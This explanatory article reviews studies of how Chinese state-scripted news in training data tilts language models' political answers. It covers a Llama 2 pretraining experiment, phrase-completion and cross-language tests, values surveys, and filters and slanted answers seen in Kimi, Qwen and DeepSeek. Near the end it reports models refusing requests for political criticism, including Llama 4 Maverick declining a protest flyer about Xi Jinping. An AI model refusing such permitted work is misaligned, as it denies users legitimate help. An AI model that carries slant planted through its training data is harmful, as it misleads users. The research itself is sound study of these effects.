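The team used two collections of what they call state-coordinated media, meaning news text that the Chinese state scripts or curates. One held about 423,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier analysis had traced to scripts from the central authorities. The other held about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Party's study app.

They compared both with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open dataset of 189 million cleaned Chinese web pages. A program broke each document into overlapping runs of five words and scored how many runs two documents shared, from 0 for none to 1 for a complete match. Menus and advertisements on web pages lower the score, so the team counted scores of 0.2 or higher as a match. Two research assistants read sample pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying from each other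 or from a shared source.

About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64%. Among pages mentioning Chinese leaders and political institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24%, and was highest for plenary sessions of the Party's Central Committee. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded every official website would still pick up a lot of official wording.

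In the paper, the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. That comparison is a little unfair, because it counts wording copied anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. When the team searched for text copied from Wikipedia in the same way, the ratio fell to 12 to 1, which is still large.

Chinese developers who train on web pages get state media text without paying for it, so the Mainstream Values Corpus can only add to what their models would have learned anyway.

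### The training experiment

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model from Meta with 13 billion adjustable internal numbers. It had seen very little Chinese, so it had probably seen almost no Chinese state media. They trained three separate copies, each on 41,517 documents of one kind:

- scripted news;
- other news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length;
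- ordinary Chinese web pages of similar length, with state-coordinated text removed.

Each copy went through 64,000 training examples of up to 512 tokens, and the team saved a version after every 6,400. To save computing power, they used a method called LoRA, which adds a small set of numbers to the model and trains only those. They then fine-tuned every saved version and the original model on the same 6,706 mostly English examples so that the models could answer questions.

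The original model and the newly trained one each answered 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. For each question, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, chose the answer that reflected better on China. If the extra training had made no difference, GPT-4o would have chosen the newly trained model's answer about half the time.

After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model won almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news had a smaller effect, and ordinary web pages had the smallest. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 examples of web pages both answered yes. The copy trained on scripted news called China a democracy and cited "people's democracy". The copy trained on other state news also answered that China was not an autocracy, but described its system as a hybrid.

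The middle result is probably the best guide to the effect of the Mainstream Values Corpus, whose basic texts seem to be mostly ordinary web news. The team drew its news from a sample of about a million articles in 46 Chinese newspapers, and the earlier analysis had classed only 5.6% of those articles as scripted. Scripted articles may well be more common on a Party newspaper's website, but the 80% figure would still overstate the likely effect of a typical article.

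The percentage also measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much, so a slightly warmer adjective counts the same as a complete reversal. With 144 questions, the margin of error is about six or seven percentage points. As a check, the team had GPT-4o rate each answer separately, and scripted news again produced the largest shift.

The results held for Llama 3.1 8B, a newer but smaller model. They weakened when the team translated the fine-tuning examples into Chinese. That matters because a Chinese developer would do much of its fine-tuning in Chinese and would use far more than 6,706 examples.

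A model with weak Chinese is also unusually easy to influence. When asked about local elections, the copy trained on web pages answered that China has a multi-party electoral system, an error that suggests it had learned little about the subject. A large Chinese model has already been trained on millions of pages about Chinese politics, so the same amount of news would probably change its answers less.

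### How much can a small share of text matter?

If DeepSeek-V3's developers had used the whole first release of the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus once, its 50 billion tokens would have made up about 0.34% of the training text. The basic texts of the Mainstream Values Corpus would have made up about 0.22%, again assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per text. Both shares would be smaller for a model trained on more text.

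These shares are small, but the Llama experiment shows that a text's share of the total is a poor guide to its influence. The first 6,400 examples contained at most 3.3 million tokens, while Llama 2's original pretraining used 2 trillion, about 600,000 times as many.

Timing explains much of the result. Every step of training adjusts the same model, so later text can partly undo what the model learned from earlier text. The team trained on the news after everything else except the short fine-tuning. A Chinese developer could do the same by saving approved text for the end of pretraining. If the developer mixed it in evenly from the start, the experiment would be a much weaker guide to the text's effect.

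The effect also depends on how concentrated state text is in particular subjects. If 1% of DeepSeek-V3's training text, or 148 billion tokens, were about Chinese politics, and that included half of the 50 billion approved tokens, approved text would make up 17% of the model's training text on that subject. I made up these proportions for illustration, but CulturaX shows the same pattern, with state text making up 1.64% of all Chinese pages and 24% of those on Party plenums.

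Developers can also repeat the text. Four passes through the 50 billion tokens would raise their share of the training run to about 1.3%. Official Chinese prose is already repetitive, because newspapers print the same set phrases in thousands of articles, and models are more likely to memorise phrases that appear often in their training data.

State media text may, however, have less influence on a model built in China than on Llama 2. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence a model most when the institution's language is scarce in the training data. Chinese was scarce in Llama 2's data but is not scarce in the data of a model built in China.

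### Signs of the effect in commercial models

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model without state media to see what changes, so the team looked for traces of the text in its output. They took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. These rates were at least as high as those for common phrases from other Chinese web pages, so the models' training data probably included state media.

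The team then asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. They translated the answers so the judges couldn't tell which language each had come from. Nine research assistants judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China 75% of the time, compared with 53% for questions that weren't about China. With a language model as the judge, the figure for questions about China ranged from 69% for Claude Sonnet to 88% for Claude Opus. Real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Party produced a similar gap.

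The gap could have other causes. Chinese authors may write more warmly about China without state direction, and companies may fine-tune their models differently in each language. To test the idea more widely, the team compared 37 countries that each have at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. When a country's press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to it in its own language than in English. This makes national pride alone a less convincing explanation, but it is only a correlation.

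Most of these tests used models from 2023 and 2024. The team later repeated the phrase test and both language comparisons with the newest models available at publication, and reports the same results. It did not repeat the training experiment, so the direct evidence of cause and effect still comes from two small Llama models.

### Values beyond politics

People's Daily Online promises to convey values, which cover more than opinions about leaders and institutions. *CVC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection built to convey values. The collection, also known as C-VARC, divides the twelve core socialist values into 50 narrower ones and contains 257,609 short rules of conduct.

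Their sources included *People's Daily* and Xuexi Qiangguo, but also ordinary users' posts on the question-and-answer site Zhihu. Before the final round of editing, more than a quarter of the rules came from two English-language collections, filtered to remove any that conflicted with Chinese values. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B model did most of the extraction, and forty people checked a sample of 36,000 rules.

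In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues used the rules to test existing models and did not train any on them. They wrote 170 scenarios on six sensitive subjects. Each offered one response based on a CVC rule, one based on a rule from the English-language collections, and one distractor. On drugs, nearly every model chose the CVC response every time. On politics, the models differed widely:

| Model or group | Chose the CVC response on politics |
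|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 (China) | 86% |
| Five Chinese annotators, on average | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 80% |
| GPT-4o (US) | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B (US) | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (China) | 39% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (US) | 29% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (US) | 25% |

Qwen's score suggests that a model's country of origin doesn't determine its values. Its developer, Alibaba, works under the same rules as its Chinese competitors, and Qwen itself had extracted the Chinese rules and written the test scenarios. A model can evidently process text expressing a set of values without favoring those values in its own answers.

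Training on such text may work better. Wu and colleagues cite a project in which Ju and colleagues used news from eight countries and found that training could adapt models to different national values.

Everyday morality seems to have changed much less in Chinese models. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys that people in both countries had already answered. One has 36 statements about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. The other consisted of 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. They ran each survey 20 times per model and compared the model's pattern of high and low ratings with each person's.

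All twenty models were closer to the American respondents than to the Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey questions, the gap was only about a tenth smaller for Chinese models than for American models. On the moral statements, the Chinese and American models did not differ detectably. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, narrowed the gap only slightly. Like the American respondents, the models were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese respondents, and less accepting of corporal punishment.

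Haslett and colleagues suggest several causes: the large amount of English text online, training on the output of American models, and fine-tuning methods that reward harmless answers. They can't tell which matters most, because the companies don't publish their training data. The survey of moral statements is also an imperfect test of nationality, because even the average Chinese response was slightly closer to individual Americans' responses than to those of individual Chinese people. The models leaned further towards the Americans than that average did.

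These findings are compatible with the Llama experiment because the surveys avoided most political questions. A model's answers can support the Party's position on Taiwan and still treat divorce as acceptable. A newspaper archive contains far more text about Taiwan than about divorce, so training on it would probably change political answers more than moral ones.

The official values are the Party's, so a developer could also satisfy the regulator with a model that answers moral questions quite differently from most Chinese people.

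### Training text, fine-tuning and filters

A model's pro-government answer may come from its pretraining text or from fine-tuning. Developers can also teach the model to refuse certain questions, or add separate software that blocks an answer before the user sees it. Chinese companies have good reason to use all of these methods, since the official standard requires tests of a model's answers as well as its data.

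Colville and colleagues separated some of these causes by testing one model, Kimi-K2-Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in two settings. They first asked it questions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where it had no internet access. They then asked the same questions on Kimi's international website, where it could search the web.

Without internet access, Moonshot's Kimi model repeated government positions on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. Moonshot's website software could not have caused this, so the slant must have come from pretraining or fine-tuning. On Kimi's website, the answers on Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom were more balanced and drew on sources such as Human Rights Watch. When asked about Xinjiang, the chatbot began an answer using international sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal. A filter appears to have acted on text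 the model had already produced.

If the more balanced answers show that foreign sources found in a search can outweigh what a model learned in training, then approved sources, such as those in People's Source, probably can too.

The effects of pretraining and fine-tuning are harder to tell apart, but differences between languages help. Alibaba's Qwen3's English answers strongly defended the government's actions in Xinjiang, while its Thai and Hindi answers cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. In the Llama experiment, training on Chinese news had the strongest effects in Chinese and in languages with similar writing systems, especially Japanese. Pretraining on Chinese news would not obviously make English answers more slanted than Thai ones, so deliberate fine-tuning in English seems a better explanation.

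The slant can also remain after developers remove a model's refusals. After DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, some developers released versions that no longer refused sensitive questions, but Colville and colleagues report that the answers still followed official lines. They found a similar slant in a model that the Japanese company Abeja built on Qwen2.5. When asked about Xinjiang in Japanese, it once replied in Chinese that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's official position.

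These tests are good at finding examples but less useful for measuring how common such examples are. The researchers normally asked each question three times, and they had no version of the same model trained without state media. Waight and colleagues report a larger comparison in which a model judge rated DeepSeek-R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of prompts. But the two models differ in their pretraining data, fine-tuning and legal obligations, so the result can't show how much of the difference in their answers is due to any one of these.

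Refusals are an especially poor measure of what a model has absorbed from state media, because American models refuse political requests too. In a *Fortune* article about the *Nature* study, Osmonbekov (2026) also reports that Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, tested ten commercial models. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused to write a protest flyer about Xi Jinping partly because such criticism could be illegal in China. A model could learn this caution about the law from a foreign article condemning Chinese censorship as easily as from *People's Daily*.
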